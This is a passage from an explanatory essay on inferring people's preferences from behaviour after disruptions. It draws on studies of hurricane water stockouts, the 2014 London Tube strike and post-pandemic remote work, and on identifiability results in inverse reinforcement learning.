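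Another ambiguity is harder to remove. Dubé and colleagues point out that a bonus for buying the same brand again and a penalty for switching brands lead to exactly the same choices. The bonus would be a form of habit, in which the familiar margarine has become better for the household. The penalty would be an obstacle to switching to a margarine the household might like more. A system that observes only purchases cannot distinguish the two, even with unlimited data, although it should preserve the habit and reduce the obstacle.

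Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, questioned whether price cuts make good shocks. A discount may coincide with an advertising campaign or better shelf placement, and these can continue after the price recovers. The household then keeps buying the discounted brand because of the advertising, and the researcher mistakes this for loyalty. A hurricane avoids this problem because its timing doesn't depend on any brand's marketing.

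Levine and Seiler used 14 hurricanes that reached the continental United States between 2006 and 2017. When a storm is forecast, people stock up on water, some brands sell out, and late shoppers have to take what is left. The main analysis covered 2,201 households that often bought water, lived in counties where demand surged, and bought some around the time of the storm. For comparison, they used 3,866 households at least 100 miles away, weighting common trends to estimate what each affected household would probably have done without a hurricane.

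They measured persistence, the share of brands in a household's purchase that it had also bought the time before. This averaged 0.66 before the storms. They compared the first purchase after a storm with the last purchase before it, skipping whatever the household had bought in the rush, because otherwise a household that went straight back to its usual brand would have looked as if it were switching.

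Levine and Seiler used a simulation to show why they needed a shock. They gave one population strong tastes and no state dependence, and another weaker tastes and a bonus for repeating the last purchase. In normal weeks both had a persistence of about 0.65, so nobody could have told them apart. After a simulated stockout, the first population recovered immediately, while the second took several weeks because the bonus kept some shoppers buying the substitute they had switched to.

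Real shoppers behaved like the first population. Persistence fell by 0.071 in the week of the hurricane and by 0.032 the week after. Over the next four weeks it was 0.010 higher than expected without the storm (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.033), so there was no sign of a lasting effect. Levine and Seiler then applied the usual price-based method to bottled water and found about as much loyalty as in margarine. If that estimate were right, persistence over those four weeks would have been 0.046 lower than expected without the storm, which is far outside the interval.

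These households went back at once and faced no switching cost, since the usual bottle was on the shelf again next to the substitute. With s equal to zero, the likelihood ratio for a single purchase is the ordinary 2.7. Their return is more valuable as evidence about the purchases before the storm. If one purchase doesn't influence the next, each is a separate piece of evidence about taste, and five in a row have the combined ratio of 148 from the earlier calculation. A shock can therefore be useful even when nobody changes their behaviour after it, because it shows how far an observer can rely on ordinary purchases as evidence of taste.

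It is less certain how far the result extends. Levine and Seiler did not observe the stockouts directly but inferred them from timing. Spending rose a week before brand switching did, which fits shelves emptying better than it fits people deliberately choosing a different water for emergencies. Only some of the affected households had to change brand, with the share of brands new to the household rising from 20% to 30%. Most of those that did change bought the substitute on only one shopping trip. There may also be little to learn about bottled water. In a column about the study, Levine and Seiler say the ideal experiment would assign people a replacement of equal quality. People in that experiment would have nothing important to learn, whereas strikes and shortages sometimes push people towards something better.

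Kong and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any record of brand choices is compatible with no loyalty effect, because sufficiently varied and changeable tastes could produce the same record. After adding price data and some mild assumptions about how people choose, they found that loyalty accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the product categories they studied.

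Car rental offers a different kind of shock, because companies sometimes give customers a free upgrade to a better class of car than they booked. Sudhir and Yang (2014), in *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch*, used these upgrades to separate what customers had chosen from what they had experienced. If a customer books a small car, is given a large one, and books a large one next time, the original booking can't explain the change, but the experience might. Sudhir and Yang found that past experience affects later choices, and that an analysis that ignores the upgrades may overstate the effect. Their result falls between the other two. A customer who goes back to the small car hasn't necessarily disliked the large one, because without a free upgrade the large one costs more.

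### What commuters learned from the Tube strike

Rail routes differ much more than bottles of water do, and passengers know little about them. The London strike of February 2014 closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of its 48 hours. Larcom and colleagues tracked passengers by the numbers on their Oyster cards, rechargeable cards used for about 80% of journeys. They selected 18,113 commuters who travelled in the morning rush on every normal working day over four weeks and on at least one of the strike days.

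The study measured how much commuters displaced by the strike reduced their use of their usual journey afterwards, then subtracted the reduction among commuters who had not been displaced. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

Deciding who belonged in which group was difficult, because the cards record where a passenger enters and leaves the network but not where they change trains. A commuter whose connecting station closed would look unaffected. Larcom and colleagues therefore tried several definitions and applied them to the people with the firmest routines, who had made an identical journey on all ten mornings before the strike. They counted someone as a switcher if they made a different journey on Friday 14 February. In the 2015 working paper, the displaced group had

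- 5.4 percentage points more switchers, if displaced meant departing from the usual journey during the strike;
- 2.6 points more, if it meant that the usual entry or exit station closed;
- between 1.2 and 2.8 points more, if it meant an unusually long or short journey, depending on the cut-off.

Larcom and colleagues think 5.4 is closest to the truth, because the other definitions put many displaced people in the wrong group. But that figure comes from sorting commuters by what they did, and people with a good alternative nearby are probably more likely to leave their usual route both during a strike and a week later. Sorting them by station closures avoids this problem but misses the closed connections. A figure between 2.6 and 5.4 seems a reasonable guess.

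The data end on the sixth working day after the strike, so the changes described as "lasting" had been observed for only about a week. The sample also includes only people who kept using the network every working day. This excludes anyone who took up cycling for good and probably most people who moved permanently to the bus, including the commuter in this example. The study therefore measures switching between rail routes and may well undercount the people who changed most.

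Larcom and colleagues argue that the switchers stayed with their new routes because they had learned something. The official Tube map is schematic, and distances on it correlate only weakly (0.22) with distances on the ground. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet passengers still pay to ride between them. The researchers measured how distorted the map was within two kilometres of each station. Displaced commuters who started from more distorted areas were generally less likely to return to their old journey, as one would expect if the strike had corrected a mistaken picture of the city. The pattern was less consistent for distortion around their destinations.

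Train speeds gave a second test. Average speeds between stations range from 15 kilometres an hour on the Hammersmith & City line to 47 on the Waterloo & City, and the map does not show these differences. Among people who used a single line, displaced commuters on slower lines were more likely to change routes. The sample was small, and the result was statistically clear under some definitions of displacement but not others. On average, the displaced group shortened its journeys by about 1% more than everyone else did, or some 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. If the whole gain came from one in twenty displaced commuters finding a better route, each of them saved almost seven minutes each way.

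It is odd that people needed a strike to find this out, since they could have tried the other routes at any time. Using a conservative value for the time saved over four years, Larcom and colleagues calculated that trying the best untested route for a single day would have to be more unpleasant than losing £380 for a rational commuter to avoid it. They considered that implausible and inferred that people experiment too little. In the version published in 2017, they wrote slightly more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour. A commuter who expected the other routes to be no better would also have had no reason to test them, however easy that was.

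All of this concerns the people who stayed with something new. By the working paper's estimate, about 95% of displaced commuters found nothing better, but their return to the old route is only weak evidence that they preferred it. On the Friday morning their usual station was open, their usual walk led to it, and doing something different took effort. In the model, going back therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 5.7 for staying with the new route. The commuters had also tried the alternatives on crowded trains running a reduced service. So for this strike the textbook theory was right that people who stay with a new route are the more informative group, though for a different reason.

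### Telling the causes apart

Habit and learning fit into the model with two changes. Replace d with m, the advantage that the commuter now believes the train to have, and let h be the amount by which using the bus has raised its value or ease. A short-sighted commuter for whom going back takes effort will do so if

m − h > s

A commuter who stays on the bus may have a low m, a high h or a high s, and we cannot tell which from a single choice. But the three respond differently to the length of the disruption, to repeated chances to choose, and to new information.

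Learning is fastest at the beginning. Suppose the bus journey varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After two trips, the commuter's estimate of the average is typically off by about 7 minutes (10/√2). After 25 trips it is off by 2, and after 100 by 1, so they learn very little from the last 75 trips. Habits build more slowly. Larcom and colleagues rely on this when they argue that 48 hours was too short for a new habit to form. If people are steadily more likely to stay with the replacement after longer disruptions, even when the extra time is well beyond what they need to get to know it, habit is a better explanation than learning. A one-off switching cost needn't grow with the length of the disruption, although people may raise it by letting a season ticket lapse or selling a car during a long one.

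Some evidence suggests that the length of a disruption matters. Levine and Seiler contrast the hurricanes they studied with an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and kept them off the shelves for several weeks. Figueroa and colleagues found that these brands had smaller market shares afterwards and that smaller brands had gained. Weeks of buying substitute beer had a lasting effect that one substitute purchase of water did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because beers differ in taste more than waters do and the drinkers may have discovered one they liked. Lockdowns lasted longer still, which makes habit a much more plausible explanation for remote work than for the Tube results. Whether a habit that makes something more enjoyable amounts to a change of taste is a separate question, which comes up again with relapse.

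Alternating between routes is the clearest sign that switching costs are small. One commuter in the London data had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, but during the strike started from Elverson Road, on the Docklands Light Railway. Afterwards, they alternated between the two routes for a while before settling on the new one. High switching costs would make this alternation unlikely. For a commuter who is indifferent between two routes, the probability of changing on a given morning is 0.5 with no switching cost and about 0.12 with a cost of 2. Four changes in a row are therefore about 310 times as probable without the cost.

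Someone who alternates between routes to compare them will eventually stop, as the Sydenham commuter did, whereas someone who is indifferent or enjoys variety will carry on. A commuter who never alternates may still have learned something. One who used to travel from Richmond to St James's Park switched on the first day of the strike to a route from North Sheen to Waterloo and used it every day from then on. The new route was faster and more reliable, and the commuter may have learned that from a single trip.

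Information should change the choices of people who stay with an option for lack of knowledge, but not of those who stay for other reasons. Suppose many commuters believe the bus takes 50 minutes, and they are told it takes 35 in normal traffic. If some who had gone back to the train now take the bus, they had gone back because of a false belief. Refunding an unused season ticket would move those who stayed because of a switching cost. Neither offer should have much immediate effect on someone who has come to enjoy the train ride. The map distortions in London and the juice displays in the Midwest are rough natural versions of such tests. Their results point towards missing knowledge as an explanation for choices of train route, and away from search costs as an explanation for choices of juice.

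A value-learning system with access to timetables could easily run the test on its own user, but a message about the bus also reminds the commuter that the bus is an option. If they change route after reading it, they may have learned the journey time, or they may merely have stopped to think about their route. For this reason, Handel counts prominent information among the measures that reduce inertia. To separate the two effects, the system would have to send some users a reminder that contained nothing they didn't already know, and compare how many people in each group changed route.

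## What a disruption adds to inverse reinforcement learning

In most of the calculations so far, the observer knew the switching cost and had to infer only which route the commuter preferred. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to infer both from the journeys, along with anything else that affects the commuter's choices. Ordinary weeks do not contain enough information for this, however many the system records. A disruption can supply the missing information, but much of it comes from the choices people make during the disruption, and less from what they do afterwards.

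### What the method assumes

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the person can be in, a set of actions they can take, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of where each action leads. It also has a reward r(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and the discount factor β from the previous section. For the commuter, the states could be riding the train and riding the bus, and the actions could be walking to the station and walking to the bus stop.

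Someone who looks ahead judges an action by its immediate reward and by where it leads:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β × (expected value of V in the next state)

Here V(x) is the value of being in state x, counting all later rewards. The softmax rule works as before, with Q in place of the utilities.

Economists and AI researchers arrived at this model separately. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, choices look random because of the hidden reasons described earlier. In the most common AI version, the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable, which makes it worthwhile to vary their choices. Rawat and Rust show that the bonus equals the average value of the economists' hidden reasons, so the two models imply the same choice probabilities. They add that it is unclear why anybody would want to be unpredictable. One answer, which economists have worked out for one-off decisions,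 is that the bonus represents the attention people save by deciding less carefully.

Both versions assume that the reward stays fixed and that the person chooses either by softmax or optimally. They also assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the person's beliefs match them, a match economists call rational expectations. Researchers usually treat β and σ as known too. A disruption makes several of these assumptions doubtful at once, because a commuter on the first morning of a strike has only a vague idea of where each action leads.

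A system that copies what people do would avoid most of this, but it may fail as soon as conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, a system that had only learned to imitate good walking failed completely, while one that had recovered the reward behind the walking found a new way to crawl.

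### Two commuters who behave alike

Suppose one commuter finds the walks to the station and the bus stop equally easy, and the two rides equally pleasant. A second commuter enjoys the train ride two units more than the bus ride but finds the walk to the station 1.8 units worse than the walk to the bus stop. The ride comes one step after the walk, so with a discount factor β of 0.9, the better ride is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units when the commuter sets out, which cancels the worse walk. Both commuters go to the station on half of all mornings, so an observer can't tell them apart from their choices on ordinary mornings, however many are recorded.

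Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this problem is general. An observer can choose any values V for the states, and there will be exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed choices:

r(x, a) = σ log P(a in state x) + V(x) − β × (expected value of V in the next state)

The journeys determine the first term but do not constrain V at all. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n numbers remain free. The commuters have two states and two actions, which leaves two free numbers. One is a constant added to every reward, which never changes a choice. The other is the trade-off between the walk and the ride.

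That trade-off makes no difference on an ordinary morning, but it would matter if the station opened a new entrance that made the walk there as easy as the walk to the bus stop. The second commuter would then take the train 86% of the time, while the first would carry on as before.

Economists often get round the problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers who abandon a story get nothing more from it, and measured the enjoyment of reading on against that baseline. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit every observed choice and then mispredict what people do when conditions change.

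### A reduced service

Suppose half the trains are cancelled, and a commuter who walks to the station has an even chance of getting a replacement bus. The first commuter still goes to the station half the time. For the second, the walk is just as unpleasant but leads to the better ride only half as often, so going to the station is worth −1.8 + 0.9 × (½ × 2) = −0.9 relative to the bus stop. This commuter goes there on only 29% of mornings, so the observer can now distinguish the two.

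Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same in both and their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a computable test. Suppose the environments share n states and have discount factors β₁ and β₂. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be their matrices of transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test places I − β₁T¹ₐ beside I − β₂T²ₐ for each action and stacks the results. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank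 is the number of linearly independent rows.

For the commuter, with β equal to 0.9 throughout, the matrix is:

| Action and current state | Normal service, train | Normal service, bus | Reduced service, train | Reduced service, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the station, from the train | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| To the station, from the bus | −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| To the bus stop, from the train | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
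| To the bus stop, from the bus | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The top and bottom rows of the matrix have the same sum as the middle two, and this is the only linear relation among the rows. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the cancellations identify the reward. Without the cancellations, the two halves of the matrix would be the same and the rank would be only 2.

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward of a simulated agent on a grid of 100 squares by comparing its behaviour at a higher and a lower rate of moves going astray. Comparing a more patient agent with a less patient one also worked.

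Both papers state their results for two agents with the same reward, but two real commuters are unlikely to share one. Rolland and colleagues point out that one person in a changing environment would do equally well, if their reward stays fixed and they adapt to the changes. A strike puts a commuter in such an environment. Krishnamurthy contrasts ordinary IRL, where the observer only watches, with revealed preference methods, where the observer varies the conditions and records the response. During a strike, someone else varies the conditions, so the observer only needs to watch.

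The informative comparison is between normal choices and choices made during the disruption. Once full service resumes, the commuter is back in the first environment. If the reward hasn't changed and the commuter knew the dynamics all along, going back to the train only adds more observations of normal choices. This agrees with the textbook theory of revealed preference, in which the observer learns nothing new from the return. It also weakens the case for ranking later behaviour above choices made during the disruption, at least when people understand what the disruption has done.

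People often don't know how a disruption has changed their options. The calculation assumed that the second commuter knew that half the trains would not run. A commuter who thought the service was normal would keep walking to the station, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the walk was no trouble.

The disruption also has to be large enough, because Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward. If one train in a hundred were cancelled, the second commuter would go to the station on 49.55% of mornings instead of 50%. An observer who already knew the normal rate would need nearly 50,000 mornings for that gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 22 if half the trains were cancelled.

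A total closure is large enough, but the theorem assumes that choices in every state are known, and nobody rides a train during a closure, so the choices people would make there are not observed. In this small example, the choices of people on the bus would be enough to make up for the missing data, but in a larger problem they might not be.

### Strikes, infections and other things nobody chooses

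The analysis so far assumes that the strike changes where actions lead but leaves the rides as pleasant as before. But buses fill up during strikes. An observer could account for this by adding the strike to the state, so that a bus ride on a strike day has its own reward. The observer then has a single environment with more states, and the identification problem returns. To choose between the two descriptions, the observer has to decide what the strike changed about the experience, which can't be determined from the journeys alone.

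A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on anything the person does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable and the reward can take any form, no number of environments will identify the reward, even up to a constant. Infection levels during a pandemic are close to exogenous for any single office worker. An observer can add ten units to the reward for every action on high-infection days without changing any of the worker's choices, because no choice makes those days more or less likely.

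In this case, the observer can no longer compare the worker's reward on different days. A worker's choices between home and the office can't show how much they want the pandemic to end, just as a commuter's choice of route can't show how much they dislike strikes. The observer may still be able to compare home with the office at a given level of infection. But if the reward for each can vary freely with that level, choices at the height of a pandemic are little evidence of what the worker wants once infections have fallen. To infer one from the other, the observer has to restrict the reward, for example by assuming that infections reduce the appeal of the office by a fixed amount per case.

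The loss can also be much larger than one constant for each level. Rolland and colleagues studied a simulated firm that decides how much to invest as its productivity, which it cannot influence, rises and falls. The model had 20 levels of productivity and 20 of capital, and the two environments differed only in how volatile productivity was. The matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 required. That leaves 248 independent ways to alter the reward without changing the firm's behaviour, and constants for the productivity levels account for only 20 of them. By analogy, a pandemic in which only the infection level varied would be a poor test of what office workers want. It would be a better test if it also changed what a day at home or in the office led to.

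When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the same data identified all three weights exactly.

A system may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a test for whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the right behaviour in a new one. The firm passed this test for a third environment with far more volatile productivity. An agent crossing a windy grid also passed after the researchers had observed its behaviour under four wind patterns, although its reward remained unidentified. Rawat and Rust cite further work, some of it from 2026, which finds that certain predictions about changed conditions hold for every reward that fits. A system that only plans the commuter's journeys could therefore work without learning how much the commuter dislikes strikes.

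### Finding d and s from two percentages

The two-environment theorem doesn't cover the commuter in the previous section who thinks only about today. With β at zero, both halves of the matrix reduce to copies of I, and the rank can't exceed 2. Changing where an action leads doesn't affect this commuter's choices, because the commuter doesn't care about later consequences. The observer needs another source of information, which in this case is what happens after the strike.

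Recall that d is the advantage of the train (A) over the bus (B), and that s is the cost of changing between them. Suppose 95.3% of train commuters stay with the train on a normal morning, and 26.9% of those whom the strike moved to the bus go back on the first morning they can. Suppose also that all commuters have the same d and s, and that σ is 1. The log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), then equal the difference in utility:

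- before the strike, d + s = log(0.953/0.047) ≈ 3
- after the strike, d − s = log(0.269/0.731) ≈ −1

Adding the two equations gives d = 1, and subtracting them gives s = 2. These commuters prefer the train, even though nearly three-quarters of them stayed on the bus that morning. If they reconsider every day, 72% will be on the train by the fifth morning, and the share will level off at about 85%.

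The strike is useful here because it moves train commuters to the bus whether they like the bus or not. Even in normal times 4.7% of train commuters switch to the bus each morning, and an observer could record how many of them later switch back. But in a real population those people chose the bus, so they probably like it more than most train commuters do.

This calculation assumed that riding the bus left d unchanged. Suppose instead that trying it lowers the train's advantage by l, either because commuters learn that the bus is better than they thought or because they get used to it. The second equation becomes d − l − s = −1, and two equations can't determine three unknowns. Every row of this table fits both percentages:

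| s | d before the strike | l | Train's advantage now | Share of those who went back who take the train again next morning | Eventual share on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% | 27% |

In the top row, the commuters still prefer the train and find changing routes a nuisance. In the third row, changing is easy, and they now prefer the bus by half a unit. A system given only the two percentages could not determine whether to help them return to the train or leave them on the bus.

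One more morning of data would show which row is right. The commuters who went back to the train now have experience of the bus, so the log-odds that they stay on the train are d − l + s. If 95% of them take the train the next day, the top row is right, and if only half do, the third row is right. The train is still the better option for these commuters if more than 73% of them take it, and the bus is better if fewer do.

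### When commuters differ

The extra morning is conclusive only if the commuters are alike. Suppose there is no switching cost, and that before the strike everyone preferred the train by three units. After trying the bus, 26% of commuters find that they prefer the train by 4.35 units, and 74% prefer the bus by the same amount. In this population too, 95.3% take the train before the strike and 26.9% go back to it afterward. Of those who go back, 95% take the train again the next morning, as in the top row of the table, even though about three-quarters of all the commuters now prefer the bus.

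Statisticians call this a selection problem. The commuters who went back to the train chose to do so, and in this population nearly all of them like it. We therefore can't learn anything about the people still on the bus from the fact that these commuters take the train again the next day.

If everyone is alike and has a switching cost of 2, another 27% of the remaining bus riders will return to the train on the second morning. In the mixed population, fewer than 2% will, because almost everyone who wanted the train has already gone back to it. A rapid fall in the rate of return is therefore a sign that people differ, although a habit that strengthens with each bus ride could also cause it.

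A second disruption would be a better check. If a burst water main closed the bus route for a day and sent everyone to the train, the observer would see a group of train riders who had not chosen to be there. The next morning, 95% of the uniform population would take the train again, but only 27% of the mixed one. A system could create a similar test by offering a free train ticket to randomly chosen bus riders and recording what they do the day after.

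### Why a choice model can't come from behaviour alone

Every result so far has relied on softmax. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming any particular choice model. They call the model a planner, a rule that takes a reward and produces behaviour, and they point out that for any reward at all there is some planner that yields the behaviour an observer has seen. The commuters with d = 1 and s = 2 could equally be any of these:

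- People who prefer the train by one unit, find changing routes costs two units, and usually choose what is better for them.
- People who prefer the bus by one unit, enjoy changing routes by two units, and usually choose what is worse for them.
- People with no preferences, who follow a fixed table of probabilities.
- People who want to do exactly whatever they do, and so never make a mistake.

Each description gives the same percentages before and after the strike. A system that has only the behaviour as evidence always risks a serious error. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does for these people, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits their behaviour.

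Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to its reward gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The fixed table of probabilities and the reward for doing whatever one does are both hardly longer than that program. The account with perverse commuters needs only a couple more minus signs than the one with sensible commuters. An account that most people would recognise as right takes more code, because it has to record which choices were mistakes and how serious each one was. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples, not a proof, and label it a conjecture.

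A program's length also depends on the programming language, and the right account could be the shortest in a sufficiently odd language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists divide what they observe into laws of nature and starting conditions, and someone could invent degenerate divisions there too. But a physicist who wants predictions can use any division that predicts correctly. A value-learning system needs the right division even when all of them predict equally well, because it will act on the reward, for example by booking a train for the sensible commuters and a bus for the perverse ones.

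A strike doesn't help with this, because each planner covers behaviour in every situation, including during and after strikes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in all of these situations. Cao and colleagues can use a second environment only because their theorem holds the choice model fixed, which leaves the reward as the only unknown.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell what a disruption did to somebody. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which an AI system takes over a person's behaviour in some situations. The behaviour could mean that the person wants something different in those situations and is pursuing it rationally, or that they want what they always wanted but can no longer act on it. Likewise, an office worker who stays at home after a lockdown could have new tastes or be stuck in a routine, and their behaviour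 before and after fits both explanations.

### Assumptions that narrow it down

Observation can't supply the missing ingredient, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake. These judgements often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share many of the assumptions.

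A fairly weak assumption is enough to rule out the perverse description of the commuters, which fits their behaviour only if they enjoy changing routes for its own sake. If an observer assumes that changing is never a pleasure, only the sensible description fits. This works only because the behaviour shows inertia. If the commuters took the train equally often whichever route they had used the day before, s would be zero in both descriptions, and the observer would have to assume directly that people choose what is better for them more often than not.

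It also helps to assume a known preference between some options, as the economists do when they fix the reward of one action. Hardly anyone wants a journey that is slower, more expensive and more crowded with nothing to make up for it. An observer who assumes this can treat such journeys as mistakes and use them to estimate how often people make mistakes.

How people reach a decision can be evidence too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win the money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. The call fits both motives, but knowing whether she worked out the odds from her own cards or went by how confident he looked could reveal which one she has. A travel app could similarly record whether a commuter compared two timetables before going back to the train. To use that record, the system still has to assume that people who compare timetables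 are looking for the route they prefer.

Some researchers try to learn the choice model from data while keeping it close to a reasonable model. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt that started from softmax and adjusted it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. They thought the approach promising, but it also depends on the normative assumption that people are roughly rational.

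### When the choice model is wrong

An assumption that makes inference possible can also lead to wrong conclusions held with high confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues, warn that a mistaken model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions.

A commuter who prefers the train by one unit and has a switching cost of 2 has a 21% chance of taking the bus on all of the first five mornings after the strike. Suppose two systems observe this, and both start with even odds between a one-unit preference for the train and a one-unit preference for the bus. The system that ignores switching costs will then assign a 99% probability to a preference for the bus, and the system that knows the switching cost will assign 79%. Both favor the wrong answer, but the second is less certain, so it might still ask the commuter before cancelling the season ticket.

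Over a longer period, the first system overestimates how much the commuter prefers the train. The commuter ends up on the train about 85% of the time, and a system that attributes all of this to taste will estimate the train's advantage at 1.7 units when it is really 1. It now correctly identifies the preferred route, but it would predict, for example, that the commuter would stay on the train after some fare rises that would in fact drive them to the bus.

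Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that a system that models human error only as random noise can fail, because people depart from rationality in systematic ways. Such a system draws the wrong inference when someone repeats the same poor choice. If the commuter plans every day to go back to the train tomorrow but keeps taking the bus, the system counts each bus journey as fresh evidence that the commuter likes the bus.

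If there were no switching cost and nothing else carried over from one day to the next, a commuter would be equally likely to take the train whether they had used the train or the bus the day before. Rates of 95% and 27% for the same person rule that out within a few weeks. A system could therefore run several choice models and give more weight to those that best predict the next journey. This will expose a model that ignores switching costs, but not one that has the commuter's preferences exactly backwards, because that model predicts every journey as well as the right one does.

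## Remote work: whose choice was the return to the office?

Unlike the commuter in the earlier examples, who chooses alone between the train and the bus, an office worker coming out of a lockdown seldom decides alone where to work. The employer sets rules on attendance, colleagues affect how useful a day in the office is, and the job market determines how risky it is to refuse to come in. The argument's first premise, that both options are open again and the person decides between them, is therefore often false for remote work.

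### From 5% of working days to a quarter

Before the pandemic, Americans worked about 5% of their full paid days away from the workplace, according to the Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future*. The most detailed record of what followed is a monthly online survey that economists have run since May 2020. *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, the survey's latest results from Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), puts the share of days worked at home at about 26% in July 2026. They calculate that the pandemic caused a permanent increase in home working equal to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate.

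Most of the fall from the 2020 peak came by 2023. People with a four-year degree worked at home on 54.5% of days in 2020, 40.0% in 2021 and 34.8% in 2023. Barrero and colleagues describe the pattern as stabilising since then, although the average for 2026 so far is four points lower, at 30.8%. Among people with no more than a high school education, the share fell from 31.4% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2023 and has stayed close to that. Monthly figures are noisy. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) gives 24.5% for January 2026 and 26.9% for March.

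Official figures also show a large, lasting rise. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that the share of workers who did at least some of their work at home rose from 24% in 2019 to 34% by 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) puts it at 35% on days worked in 2025. A different official measure, which counts people who teleworked for pay during a given week, averaged only 22.4% that year. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) found that such gaps between surveys shrink greatly when researchers use the same definition of home working, the same population and similar questions.

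Many people never had the choice to work from home. In June 2026, 59% of workers in finance and insurance teleworked, compared with 3.9% in hotels and restaurants, according to *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A cook's return to the kitchen after a lockdown is no evidence of whether the cook would prefer to work from home. Even among people who can work from home, few do so all week. Over the past year, 12% of American full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their week and 62% worked entirely on site.

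### Who decides how many days?

Let w be the number of days a week a worker would like to spend at home, and e the largest number the employer allows. If nothing else matters, then

days at home = min(w, e)

Someone who works at home two days a week when the employer allows three wants exactly two. If the employer allows only two, the same worker wants at least two, and perhaps five. If the employer allows none, the worker is in the office every day, however many days they want at home. So an observer who doesn't know how many days the employer allows can't tell whether a worker's schedule reflects the worker's preference or the employer's limit.

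Employers' limits on home working seem to matter for many Americans. Barrero and colleagues ask workers how many days a week their employer plans for them to work at home, and the average has stayed between 1.3 and 1.5. Actual home working has been close to those plans since mid-2022. But people who have worked at home since 2020 say they would like about half a day a week more than they get. Employers also offer fewer fully remote jobs and more fully on-site ones than employees want. Buckman and colleagues found that desired home working exceeds actual home working in every major demographic group, and that the gap is larger for women, less educated workers and those with young children.

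In practice an employer's limit is rarely absolute, because people can ignore it or leave. Suppose a worker prefers either home or the office by one unit of utility, and the risk to their job from refusing a return-to-office mandate lowers the utility of staying home by five units. Under the softmax rule with σ equal to one, a worker who prefers the office goes in with probability 0.998, and one who prefers home goes in with probability 0.982. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so going in is almost no evidence of which the worker prefers. Staying home despite the mandate is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.3 in favour of a preference for home, but very few people will do it.

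The penalty for refusing to go in is larger when jobs are scarce. If other jobs are plentiful and the penalty is only one unit, the worker who prefers home will go in half the time. If jobs become scarce and the penalty rises to five units, the same worker will go in 98% of the time, even though their preference hasn't changed.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. In *Office Visits Retreat From 2025 High Despite Modestly Stricter RTO Policies*, the property firm Orion summarises a Savills report, which noted that unemployment had reached 4.3% in March 2026 and that a cooling labour market could shift leverage back to employers. Davis (2026) reported in *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* that office visits rose by 6% between January and June. Workers may have warmed to the office or become more worried about their jobs, and a count of visits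 can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Australia's uneven lockdowns

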